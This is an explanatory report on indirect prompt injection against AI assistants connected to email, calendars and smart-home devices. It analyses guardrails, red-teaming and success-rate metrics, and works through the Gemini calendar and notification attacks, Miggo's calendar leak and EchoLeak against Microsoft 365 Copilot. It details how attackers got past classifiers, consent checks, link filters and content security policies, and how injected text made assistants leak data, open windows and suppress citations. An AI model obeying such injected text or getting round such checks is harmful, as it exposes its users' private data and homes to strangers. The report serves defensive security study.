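# Limits of guardrails and red-teaming for AI assistants connected to email, calendars and smart-home devices

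## How a connected assistant is attacked, protected and tested

A connected assistant is a program that can read a person's accounts and act through them, or through devices in the person's home. It is built on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Depending on the device, Google's Gemini can search a mailbox, schedule a meeting, open a file in cloud storage or switch on the lights. Microsoft and OpenAI offer assistants with similar abilities, and there are also open-source ones.

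An assistant that manages email has to read messages, and anyone who knows the address can send one. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that text in a message, an invitation or a web page can make such an assistant act for a stranger with its owner's permissions. Developers respond with guardrails, which are measures around or inside the model meant to stop harmful input, output or actions. They also practise red-teaming, which means attacking their own system, or inviting others to, so that they find its weaknesses before real attackers do.

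### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "what is on my calendar today?". The model's only input is its context, which is all the text it is given before it produces an output, whoever wrote that text. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, any earlier conversation and the question, but not the calendar. The model first outputs a tool call, a request for ordinary software to carry out an action, in this case fetching today's entries. The software fetches the entries and adds them to the context, including their titles and descriptions. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces the answer that the user sees.

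He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write this loop in a compact form. At step t the context is

Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the model's earlier outputs and the O's are whatever the tools returned. The model draws its next output Aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on Hₜ. If Aₜ contains a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result Oₜ, and the loop goes round again; if it contains none, the loop ends. Strangers can write into the O's, and the O's sit in the same Hₜ as the user's task.

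*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Gemini as having a central model that plans the steps and hands the calendar step to a specialised component. That component keeps its own context private and returns only its output, but when the user asks about the day's events, the output is the list of events. A stranger who knows the user's email address can send an invitation, and under a permissive calendar setting it appears in the calendar before the user has responded. The next time the user asks about the day's events, the title the stranger gave the event enters the central model's context. Nassi and colleagues used this route to open the windows of a flat.

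### Why the model cannot simply ignore the stranger

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In this attack, which is nearly thirty years old, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. The fix is to send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because a model handles everything as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*,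 says that these systems cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data and that there are infinitely many possible attacks.

"No ability" is probably too strong. Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark it as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train models to give text from tools no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent these tags internally. They put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag.

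They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe for "own reasoning" with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that attributed the entire conversation to the user. The score depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. In other models, text that sounded like a user still registered mostly as a user's words when the tags marked it as tool output.

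Across 1,000 attempts to make a model with tools leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured the most. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested for cause by rewording a set of attacks to keep the argument and remove the imitated style. Success fell from 61% to 10%. So models do carry information about who wrote what, but it depends most on style, which a stranger can imitate.

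### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will read, without interacting with the assistant directly. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion tools and against applications they had built for the purpose. They also identified personal assistants that read and send email as a likely target.

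In a direct attack, which practitioners call a jailbreak, the user works against the model, usually to extract something it should refuse to write. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim of an instruction that someone else has injected. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that even a model that never produces hateful or dangerous text could obey such an instruction. The instruction may be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an email, that is wrong only because of who made it. A good score on a test of harmful content is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist indirect attacks.

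### The guardrails a request meets

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the layers of defense around Gemini. This is one vendor's list, but the same kinds of measures appear throughout the research literature. Each depends on an assumption about the attacker, the user or the designer.

A classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmless or as a likely attack, first checks the retrieved calendar entries. Gemini then blocks the answer, drops the suspect items or lets everything through, depending on how much of the material looks malicious. Google trained these classifiers on a catalogue of attacks that it and outside researchers had collected, so it is assuming that new attacks will resemble earlier ones. According to He and colleagues, many defences stop the textbook phrasings but do much worse when the same demand reads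 like routine office procedure. Blocking known phrases is weaker still because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword without limit. Classifiers also flag harmless text by mistake. Shi and colleagues tested a simple filter for statistically odd text, set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless material, which is already a lot for a busy mailbox. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because well-written prose is not statistically odd.

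Text that passes the classifier reaches a model trained to ignore embedded instructions. To train Gemini 2.5 this way, Shi and colleagues generated a large set of artificial conversations, inserted attacks that had worked, and paired each with a response that continued the user's task. The training is meant to help against attacks outside the set too, but whether it does depends on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might resist. It might detect that the text came from a tool, which would work against any wording, or it might match the wording to something from training, which fails once the wording changes. Nobody can tell which from the model's responses to familiar attacks. General progress doesn't guarantee resistance either, since Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are in some cases easier to attack.

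Google also surrounds retrieved content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Position seems to matter a good deal. In the DeepMind tests, a warning placed after the retrieved text worked much better than explanations and examples placed before it. However, that warning told the model not to reveal private information in its response, which is inconvenient for a user who wants the assistant to share some details with someone they trust.

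Designers can also restrict what leaves the system. An application that loads an outside image or link can send data to whoever runs the server, so Gemini does not display external images and removes links to sites that Google lists as unsafe. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so they hold however persuasive the injected text is. But they are complete only if the designers have thought of every route out, and they do little about harm that travels by a permitted route. A paper by He and colleagues separates attacks that need an extra tool, such as one that makes a payment when the user asked for a summary, from attacks that only change the details of an action the user did ask for. Limits on tools can stop the payment, but not a post that the user wanted to publish and that now contains the attacker's words.

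Some actions go ahead only after the user answers a confirmation request. Gemini, for example, may issue one before it deletes calendar events. This guardrail depends on designers choosing the right actions to ask about, and on users reading each request and being able to judge it. Each additional request also makes the assistant less convenient, which gives vendors a reason to limit the actions that require one.

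Monitoring comes last. David C recommends that operators log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failures leave traces. That assumes that the refining happens where the defender can see it. A vendor with a view of every account may well notice. A company that watches only its own employees' assistants may not, because an attacker can practise on a private account. (Nassi and colleagues ran all of their experiments on their own accounts, in their case to avoid harming anyone.)

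### Red-teaming, by people and by programs

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google looks for weaknesses in its products. Staff attack the products by playing adversaries of realistic users. Programs generate attack texts and revise them based on the results. Google rewards outside researchers for what they report and invites some of them to live events where they can attack features before release. After release, it also collects attacks published by others. Staff reproduce and catalogue each discovery, and a generator writes variants of it. Google uses the variants to retrain the guardrails and to test them, with each guardrail switched on and then off. In urgent cases, a configuration change can block an attack sooner than retraining could.

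Each round of this cycle starts from an attack that someone has already found. Variants of that attack widen the coverage, presumably most for attacks similar to known ones.

Programs took over much of the work because testing by hand was impractical. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections manually, but could not keep up with the pace of new models and the randomness of model outputs. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts, and a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10. But a person still has to set up the scenario. In the DeepMind work, the researchers chose which tool the attack would abuse, which secret it would target and what would count as success, and the program searched for wording within those choices.

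### What an attack success rate means

Such work usually produces an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on the stated rules for what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Shi and colleagues counted a success only if the model issued a correctly formed tool call that sent the private item to the attacker. They tried each attack text on 500 conversations that had not been used to design it, and for each method they reported the result of the best text out of fewer than twenty. An average over all the texts would have given a lower rate for the same model.

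A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent.

Test rules differ most in whether the attacks are static or adaptive. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. In an adaptive test, somebody designs attacks against a particular defence and revises them after each failure. In DeepMind's report, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 were tested on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, and they succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% against the specially trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let their programs develop new attacks against Gemini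 2.5 itself, and the strongest of three methods reached a success rate of 94.6% in the calendar scenario.

The two figures are not fully comparable. The fixed set covered five tools and three kinds of secret, while the 94.6% is the best result in one scenario, where the other two methods reached 59.6% and 0%. The tests also used the spring 2025 model without the product's guardrails. Adding the warning described above reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%, so defences can help. But relying on the static result alone would have led to a false conclusion, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

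*AttriGuard* reports the same pattern. Its own defence reruns a step with outside text made less like a command and checks whether the assistant still makes the same tool call. On Gemini 2.5, this defence let through no static attacks and 6.6% of adaptive ones. Rival defences that had done well on static attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of adaptive ones. The ranking deserves some caution because it comes from the team that built one of the defences.

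Tests with adaptive attackers, who tailor their attacks to the defence, may exaggerate what a typical attacker achieves and still miss the best attack available. The adaptive attacker in He and colleagues' tests knows the defence and the user's exact task and can watch the assistant's responses. They consider such an attacker unlikely in the real world. Automated search for attacks can also fail. In 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method that DeepMind tried, attacks tuned to the defence did worse than attacks developed without it, probably because the defence gave the search poor feedback.

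### What a test can and cannot establish

An attack text's success rate is the probability that it works, taken over the users who might receive it and the requests they might make. A static test reports roughly the average success rate of a set of texts known by some date. An outsider who studies the product after release is looking for just one text with a high success rate, and can search among all possible texts. The most successful text in the test set can't have a higher success rate than the most successful text overall, so a test can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. A good result is reassuring only to the extent that the test set resembles what attackers will later choose. Adaptive testing improves on this by searching beyond the set, within the limits of its budget and the scenarios that somebody thought to set up.

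The function p also describes only one product on one date. If the assistant gains a new tool, or a memory that lasts between conversations, old measurements no longer describe it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as a document that corrupts an assistant's memory today and changes its behaviour weeks later. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. Assistants with long-term memory were already on the market, however, so we need to check against actual cases whether the search before release finds the kinds of attack that outsiders find afterwards, and how long people have a new ability before anyone has searched it properly for attacks.

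## Gemini, calendar invitations and smart-home devices

Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations and emails to make Google's Gemini open a home's windows, leak data and start a video call. After Google repaired Gemini, one of them, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, reproduced most of these effects through phone notifications, as he describes in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). Another company, Miggo, used an invitation to copy private meetings into a calendar event that the attacker could read. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) covers that attack.

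These were controlled demonstrations by researchers, who reported their findings to Google. The Hacker News wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had used Yair's technique in a real attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | Round one: three researchers report their attacks to Google |
| May 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes its own tests of the Gemini models |
| 13 June 2025 | Google describes its layered defences |
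| 26 June 2025 | Google gives the researchers a statement that new defences are in place |
| August 2025 | The round-one paper appears |
| 17 August 2025 | Round two: SafeBreach reports the notification attacks to Google |
| 14 November 2025 | Google confirms that an improved classifier stops them |
| 19 January 2026 | Miggo publishes its calendar attack, which Google has already repaired |
| 2 April 2026 | Google describes how it searches for new attacks on Workspace |
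| 3 June 2026 | SafeBreach publishes the notification attacks |

### What an invitation could do

Only Gemini's central model can start a specialised component, so the calendar component can't start the one that runs household devices. This restriction doesn't protect the user once the central model has received a list of events that includes an event title written by a stranger.

Google also stopped injected text from immediately triggering an unrelated component. According to SafeBreach, the researchers got past this by delaying the action until the user sent another message. The guardrail apparently relied on the assumption that the user wants whatever Gemini does after their message. Johann Rehberger, another security researcher, had already published this delaying technique, so the first round was at least partly a known attack that still worked.

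Nassi and colleagues tested the attack on Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They describe 14 scenarios in five classes.

| Threat class | What goes wrong | Scenarios and the researchers' risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini gives the user the attacker's content during one session | Abusive content (High), spam (Medium), phishing (Very High) |
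| Long-term memory poisoning | False information stays in Gemini's memory across sessions | Disinformation (Low) |
| Tool misuse | The component that read the attacker's text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different component acts for the attacker | Opening windows (Critical), switching on a boiler (High), turning on lights (High) |
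| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (Medium), locating the user (High), streaming video of the user (Critical), leaking meetings (Very High), leaking emails (Critical), a worm that sends itself to the user's contacts (Critical) |

The paper's headline count includes all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but the evidence for them is uneven. In the detailed descriptions, the researchers extrapolate phishing from the spam attack and the worm from the email leak, and they take the disinformation scenario from Rehberger's earlier work. One of the leaks they describe revealed only the titles of six meetings, and the other only the subject line of an email. The ratings reflect what an attacker could do with the same access, which is reasonable in a risk assessment but goes beyond what the researchers did. The evidence for the physical effects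 is stronger, since the researchers filmed Gemini opening the windows, switching on the boiler and turning on the lights.

A Google Calendar setting determines whether a stranger's invitation appears in the user's calendar. The calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default. They also point out that the known-senders option does little against a boss, a spouse or a former friend, who may have the most reason to find out where someone is.

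### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The method assigns each threat an impact and a likelihood, then combines the two in a matrix.

They rate financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical, and use the highest rating as the overall impact. A financial loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical. Revealing the victim's neighbourhood is a moderate privacy harm, while revealing emails, passwords or live video is critical.

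Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

L = (equipment + expertise + window of opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

Equipment scores 3 if the attack needs only a laptop or a phone. Expertise scores 3 if a layperson could carry out the attack, 2 if it takes degree-level knowledge of computing, and 1 if it takes doctorate-level knowledge of AI. The window of opportunity is how often the attacker gets a chance to attack. Knowledge scores 2 if the attacker needs only the victim's email address, and 0 if the attacker needs details of how Google built the assistant. Preparation scores 3 if it takes less than a day. User interaction scores 3 if the victim does nothing, 2 if the victim does something routine, such as asking about meetings, and 0 if the attack needs a lot of help from the victim. An average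 score of 2.4 or more is "very likely", 1.8 to 2.4 is "likely", 1.2 to 1.8 is "moderately likely", 0.6 to 1.2 is "unlikely", and anything lower is "very unlikely".

The researchers rate the financial impact of the attack on the windows as negligible and its operational impact as minor, because the user can close the windows again. They rate the safety impact as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical, because someone could photograph the resident at home, so the overall impact is critical. The first column below has the likelihood scores they describe for this attack, and the second has the scores they expected if Google adopted five measures they proposed.

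| Factor | Without the five measures | With the five measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.50 (very likely) | 1.17 (unlikely) |

The matrix rates a critical impact as a Critical risk if it is very likely, Very High if likely, High if moderately likely, and Medium if unlikely or very unlikely. The risk for the windows therefore starts at Critical and would end at Medium. If a reader finds "critical" too strong for a possible photograph and uses the severe safety rating instead, the starting risk would still be Very High.

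Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed carry a High to Critical risk, but they list only ten of the 14 threats at those levels, which is 71%. The small difference may come from the video-streaming attack, which they carried out both by invitation and by email. Counting it twice gives 11 out of 15, or 73%.

Thirteen of the 14 scenarios have the same likelihood rating because the attacks arrive in much the same way and the method treats them as equally easy. Phishing is the exception because the victim also has to hand over personal details, which lowers the average to 2.17. The threats are therefore ranked almost entirely by impact. "Very likely" means that an attack is easy to mount, not that it happens or succeeds often. The researchers demonstrated that the attacks worked but give no success rates.

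The five measures that produce the second column are:

- keeping each component's context separate from the others;
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules, for example for offensive words or attempts to call another component;
- comparing what Gemini would do with and without the outside text, and asking the user if the two differ;
- asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data;
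- preventing chains of components, and asking the user to confirm each further tool that a component uses in one step.

The researchers judged that, with all five in place, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, a high level of AI expertise, detailed knowledge of the guardrails and several months. Six threats would fall to Medium, four to Low and four to Very Low.

This forecast covers measures that nobody had yet built into Gemini as a set, and Google's own repairs only partly overlap with them. It is also sensitive to small changes, because the average of 1.17 is just below the 1.2 boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". One more point on any factor, for example because the attack takes three weeks to prepare instead of three months, would raise the average to 1.33 and move all six Medium threats back to High.

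### What Google had tested, and what it changed

Google was also testing Gemini, and in May 2025 Shi and colleagues published results for two scenarios, one with email and one with a calendar, that they considered representative of a larger set. In the calendar scenario, the attacker shares an event with the user and succeeds if Gemini writes the user's private information into the event's description.

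Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections using material that included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which let it test whether resistance would carry over to a tool the training had not covered. The strongest attack method tested, in which a program writes attacks in ordinary language, succeeded 99.8% of the time in the email scenario against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. In the calendar scenario, its success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The success rate of attacks that add strings of random characters fell from 74.8% to 4.2% with email and from 98.6% to zero with the calendar.

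The drop averages about 47 percentage points over all six comparisons, but this overstates the practical benefit, because an attacker who writes an invitation will probably use ordinary language, and the training helped least against ordinary language aimed at the calendar. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made the training less effective here.

Tests in the form that Shi and colleagues published would probably not have found the attack on the windows. They counted an attack as successful only if Gemini leaked the private information in the response immediately after the attacker's text, but the attack on the windows took effect only after the user sent another message. Both published scenarios are also about stealing data. The wider evaluation included other harms, such as payments made on the user's behalf, but Shi and colleagues don't mention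 household devices.

Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days to develop fixes. On 26 June, 124 days after the report, it gave them a statement to include in their paper. Google said that it had brought forward work already under way and assigned several teams to it. Users would now have to approve risky operations that involved Workspace data, crossed from one application to another or controlled a device. Google had also improved its detection of unsafe links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the researchers' attacks, and many variations of them, to check that the defences worked.

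In the statement, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the attack opened real windows. The statement is otherwise careful. Google credits the researchers and claims only that the defences are robust against the attacks they reported, a claim that later held up.

The first round of experiments provides little evidence of how good these defences were. Nassi and colleagues note that the layers Google describes were either ineffective or not yet deployed at the time. Google wrote on 13 June that it was still rolling out the classifiers. Gemini could already read strangers' invitations and control devices in people's homes before all of its protections were in place. The second round tested the repaired product.

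### The second round: phone notifications

On Android, a component of Gemini can read the user's notifications aloud and reply to them. Notifications contain text written by the sender, so anyone who can trigger one on the phone can put text into Gemini's context. SafeBreach lists SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger as possible routes. A user who has tightened the calendar settings still receives text messages, though Yair exaggerates in calling the number of routes effectively infinite.

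Yair first tried the delaying technique from the first round, but it failed every time because Google had fixed the flaw it already knew about. He then found that he could set up an exchange that the check interpreted differently from the user, so that it treated the user's innocent reply as consent.

This restored almost all the effects of the first round. Yair could again make Gemini produce spam, phishing messages and abuse; control windows, boilers and lights; open web pages that revealed the user's location or downloaded a file; and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. For the video demonstration, he set up the test phone so that a harmless web address led to his own server.

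SafeBreach's list of restored effects doesn't include the thefts of emails and meeting titles. In the first round, the stolen text left the phone as part of a web address. Yair observed that Gemini now seemed to refuse addresses with extra data attached, even on sites that Google considers safe. This could plausibly explain the omission, though SafeBreach doesn't say so. If so, a fixed rule about what may leave the phone held up better than the check on the user's consent.

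SafeBreach also presents two effects as new. One is that an attack can persist. Yair got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. The first-round researchers had not managed either, although Rehberger had already shown that outsiders could write to Gemini's memory. Because the memory belongs to the account, something received on the user's phone can affect what Gemini does on their computer or smart speaker.

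The other new effect is a fake message from a real contact. An attacker could make Gemini announce the message and attribute it to someone whose real notification was waiting on the phone, without needing to know a name. Tool limits and confirmation requests don't help, because the attack runs no tools and operates no household devices. A driver who hears the assistant read out an instruction attributed to their manager has little reason to doubt it.

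SafeBreach reported all this on 17 August 2025, 52 days after Google's statement about its new defences. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. As The Hacker News notes, the fix is on Google's servers, so users have nothing to install. Users who would rather not rely on it can disconnect the component that reads notifications or revoke its Android permission.

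Yair had exposed a weakness in how Gemini established that a user had agreed to something, but the improvement Google confirmed was to the classifier, which acts before Gemini checks for consent. The improved classifier may well catch these attacks and many like them. But if someone finds wording that it misses, safety again depends on the consent check, and SafeBreach doesn't say whether Google changed that as well.

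### What this does to the estimate of remaining risk

The second round casts doubt on how Nassi and colleagues arrived at their forecast. It doesn't directly refute the forecast, because Google had not adopted their five measures as a package. They assumed that an attacker facing good guardrails would need special hardware, months of preparation and inside knowledge of the implementation, but Yair worked from outside, by trial and error, and didn't need Google's design documents. He is an expert and knew the product well, so his success doesn't mean that anyone could have done it.

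As an illustration, we can score the notification attack on the windows by the same method, leaning in Google's favour. Expertise stays at 1, preparation time at 0 and window of opportunity at 3, as in the forecast. User interaction drops to 1 because the user must both ask for notifications and reply. Equipment gets a 3 because the attack needs only a way to send messages, and knowledge gets a 2 because the attacker needs a way to reach the victim but nothing from inside Google. The average is 10/6, or 1.67, which is "moderately likely" and raises the risk from Medium in the forecast to High.

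That is the risk from someone who has to discover the attack. A person who copies a working method needs less skill and hardly any preparation. With expertise at 2 and preparation time at 3, the average becomes 2.33 and the risk Very High. The forecast has only one score for both people, although most attackers in ordinary cybercrime are copying somebody else. (This also explains why it matters that SafeBreach waited until June 2026 to publish, more than six months after the repair.)

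As Nassi and colleagues describe them, three of the five measures end by asking the user to confirm something: the comparison with and without outside text, the check on operations that involve outside data, and the limit on using several tools in one step. All three can fail together if an attacker gets the user to agree to an action without understanding it, whereas the forecast treats the measures as obstacles that add up. The other two measures, separate contexts and fixed rules, don't depend on the user in this way. Whether those two alone would have stopped Yair is unknown, as nobody has reported testing the full set.

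The risk from these particular attacks presumably fell again after November 2025, but the method can't measure by how much, because its scores are judgements about what the next attacker will need.

### A leak through the calendar itself

According to The Hacker News, Miggo's attack from January 2026 used instructions placed in the description of a calendar invitation. Gemini followed them when the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule. It summarised the user's private meetings for a given day, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

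The attack showed that malicious text does not always look malicious. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo's explanation that the instructions were plausible as a user request. Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, likewise describes natural-language instructions that got past Gemini's defences. People ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events, so a classifier that blocked such requests would make the calendar feature useless.

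The second assumption was that creating an event is safe enough to do without asking the user. Google's example of an operation that may need confirmation is deleting events, which is more obviously destructive. But creating an event that other people can see can also publish information. The data never left Google Calendar, so the rules about links and images did not apply. In that respect the attack differs from EchoLeak, an email that got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

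This would be tool misuse in the classification from the first round, because the calendar component both read the attacker's text and carried out the action. Nassi and colleagues had rated tool misuse a Medium risk, based on deleted appointments. On their scale, leaking someone's meetings is a severe privacy harm, which would raise the rating to Very High. They also relied on only one of their five measures against tool misuse, the limit on using several tools in one step.

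Google's own researchers had already described the basic route of Miggo's attack. In a calendar scenario that Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025, an attacker shares an event and the model writes private information into an event description, where the attacker can read it. Miggo's attack used a new event instead of the shared one, and stole details of other meetings instead of a passport number or another secret from the conversation. Either the product's other guardrails didn't cover this kind of attack or they failed to detect this version of it, and it isn't clear from the public accounts which.

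SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed and fixed the vulnerability, but gives no date for either. Miggo may have found it before or after the classifier improvements of November 2025, so the discovery isn't evidence that those improvements failed.

Google's most detailed later account, by Gavish in April 2026, describes a central system of rules for tool calls, links and chains of tools, and simulated attacks on complete products such as Gmail and Docs. Such simulations could measure how often attacks succeed against a product with its guardrails in place. The other evidence leaves this unclear, because DeepMind's published success rates are for models without the product's guardrails, and the outside researchers attacked the actual product but gave few rates. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often, but doesn't give a success rate for the guarded product.

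His account is about Workspace and does not mention household devices. For those devices, Google promised in a June 2025 statement that users would have to explicitly approve risky operations. Within two months, Yair had a way to bypass that approval.

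## EchoLeak: an email that got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send a company's confidential data to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, got past several guardrails that were already running, so it is a useful case for studying how much protection a vendor gains by combining imperfect guardrails.

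One of Aim's founders told Fortune (2025) that the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions. Microsoft took longer than that to repair the flaw. The Decoder reports that it released a first fix in April, but that new problems surfaced in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws.

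Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the GCVE (2025) entry, which lists both scores, the two organizations rated the attack as easy and the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft also assumed that the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

No real attack is known. Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had let it fix the problem before it affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. A victim would hardly have noticed anything, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attack happened. However, any stolen data would have passed through one of Microsoft's own services, so Microsoft presumably had a chance to look for it.

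### What Copilot could read, and why nobody had to click

Ravia (2025) gives Aim's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. When an employee asks Copilot a question, software first searches for relevant material in the employee's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files and Teams chats, and in the company's internal SharePoint sites. It adds what it finds to the context, and the model uses it to answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

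Only employees can ask Copilot questions, and it searches only what the person asking is allowed to open. That includes their mailbox, so these restrictions don't keep out a stranger's email. If the email looks relevant to a question, Copilot adds it to the same context as the internal files.

An attacker therefore needs the search to pick their email. Such systems often represent each passage of text as a point in a mathematical space and retrieve the passages whose points are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject is close to few questions. Aim's researchers wrote a long one that covered many subjects employees ask about, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

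The injected text then made the model include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. When the browser displayed the answer, it loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out. This is why Aim called the attack "zero-click". The victim did have to use Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but any ordinary question that made Copilot retrieve the email was enough.

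The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including retrieved documents and the earlier conversation, but not the whole mailbox at once.

### What each guardrail assumed

Microsoft's first guardrail was a classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. It relied on such instructions looking different from ordinary business mail, but Aim's email was written as if to the employee and never mentioned an assistant. Ravia says classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce. More data would probably help only up to a point, since plenty of legitimate business mail also asks people to do things. Miggo's calendar invitation later got past Gemini's defences in much the same way.

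The next defence was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It depended on recognising every way of writing a link. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, which has more than one form for links and images. The filter caught the usual form of link but missed a less common one. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, credits Microsoft for the filter but says the company forgot the other form. The filter had the same gap for images, which let the attack work without the click that a link needed.

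The browser then enforced a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft sites were, on the assumption that data sent to a Microsoft site stays with Microsoft. Aim's researchers searched those sites for a service that would contact an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint that worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then one in Teams that required no action by the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data to the attacker's server.

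Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have led a suspicious employee to the stranger's email. That safeguard works only if a document can't influence whether Copilot cites it. The stranger had included a request that the reader not refer to the email, and Copilot didn't cite it.

The link filter and the browser's list are fixed rules in ordinary code. In the Gemini case, a rule of this kind seems to have worked better than the check on the user's consent. In EchoLeak, both rules failed because they were incomplete, and training the model to resist persuasion would not have fixed either rule.

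Microsoft had seen the general route before. *Trust No AI* (2024) records a flaw found in the same product in February 2024, in which an email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, six months before Aim's report. Willison had seen similar attacks on about a dozen products, all of which combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A tester who started from the 2024 flaw would have been searching in the right area but would still have had to find the neglected notation and the relay through Teams.

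Many companies were exposed by the time Aim reported the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, at least half a year earlier.

Ravia thinks the warning sign in EchoLeak was that text from outside the company told the model to use data from inside it, and that defenders should look for this rather than for suspicious wording. He calls it an "LLM scope violation". Aim sells protection against this, and Willison doubts that the pattern is new enough to need its own name. Still, the idea suggests a rule that doesn't depend on how an attacker phrases things. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it, which they argue would make EchoLeak fail by design.

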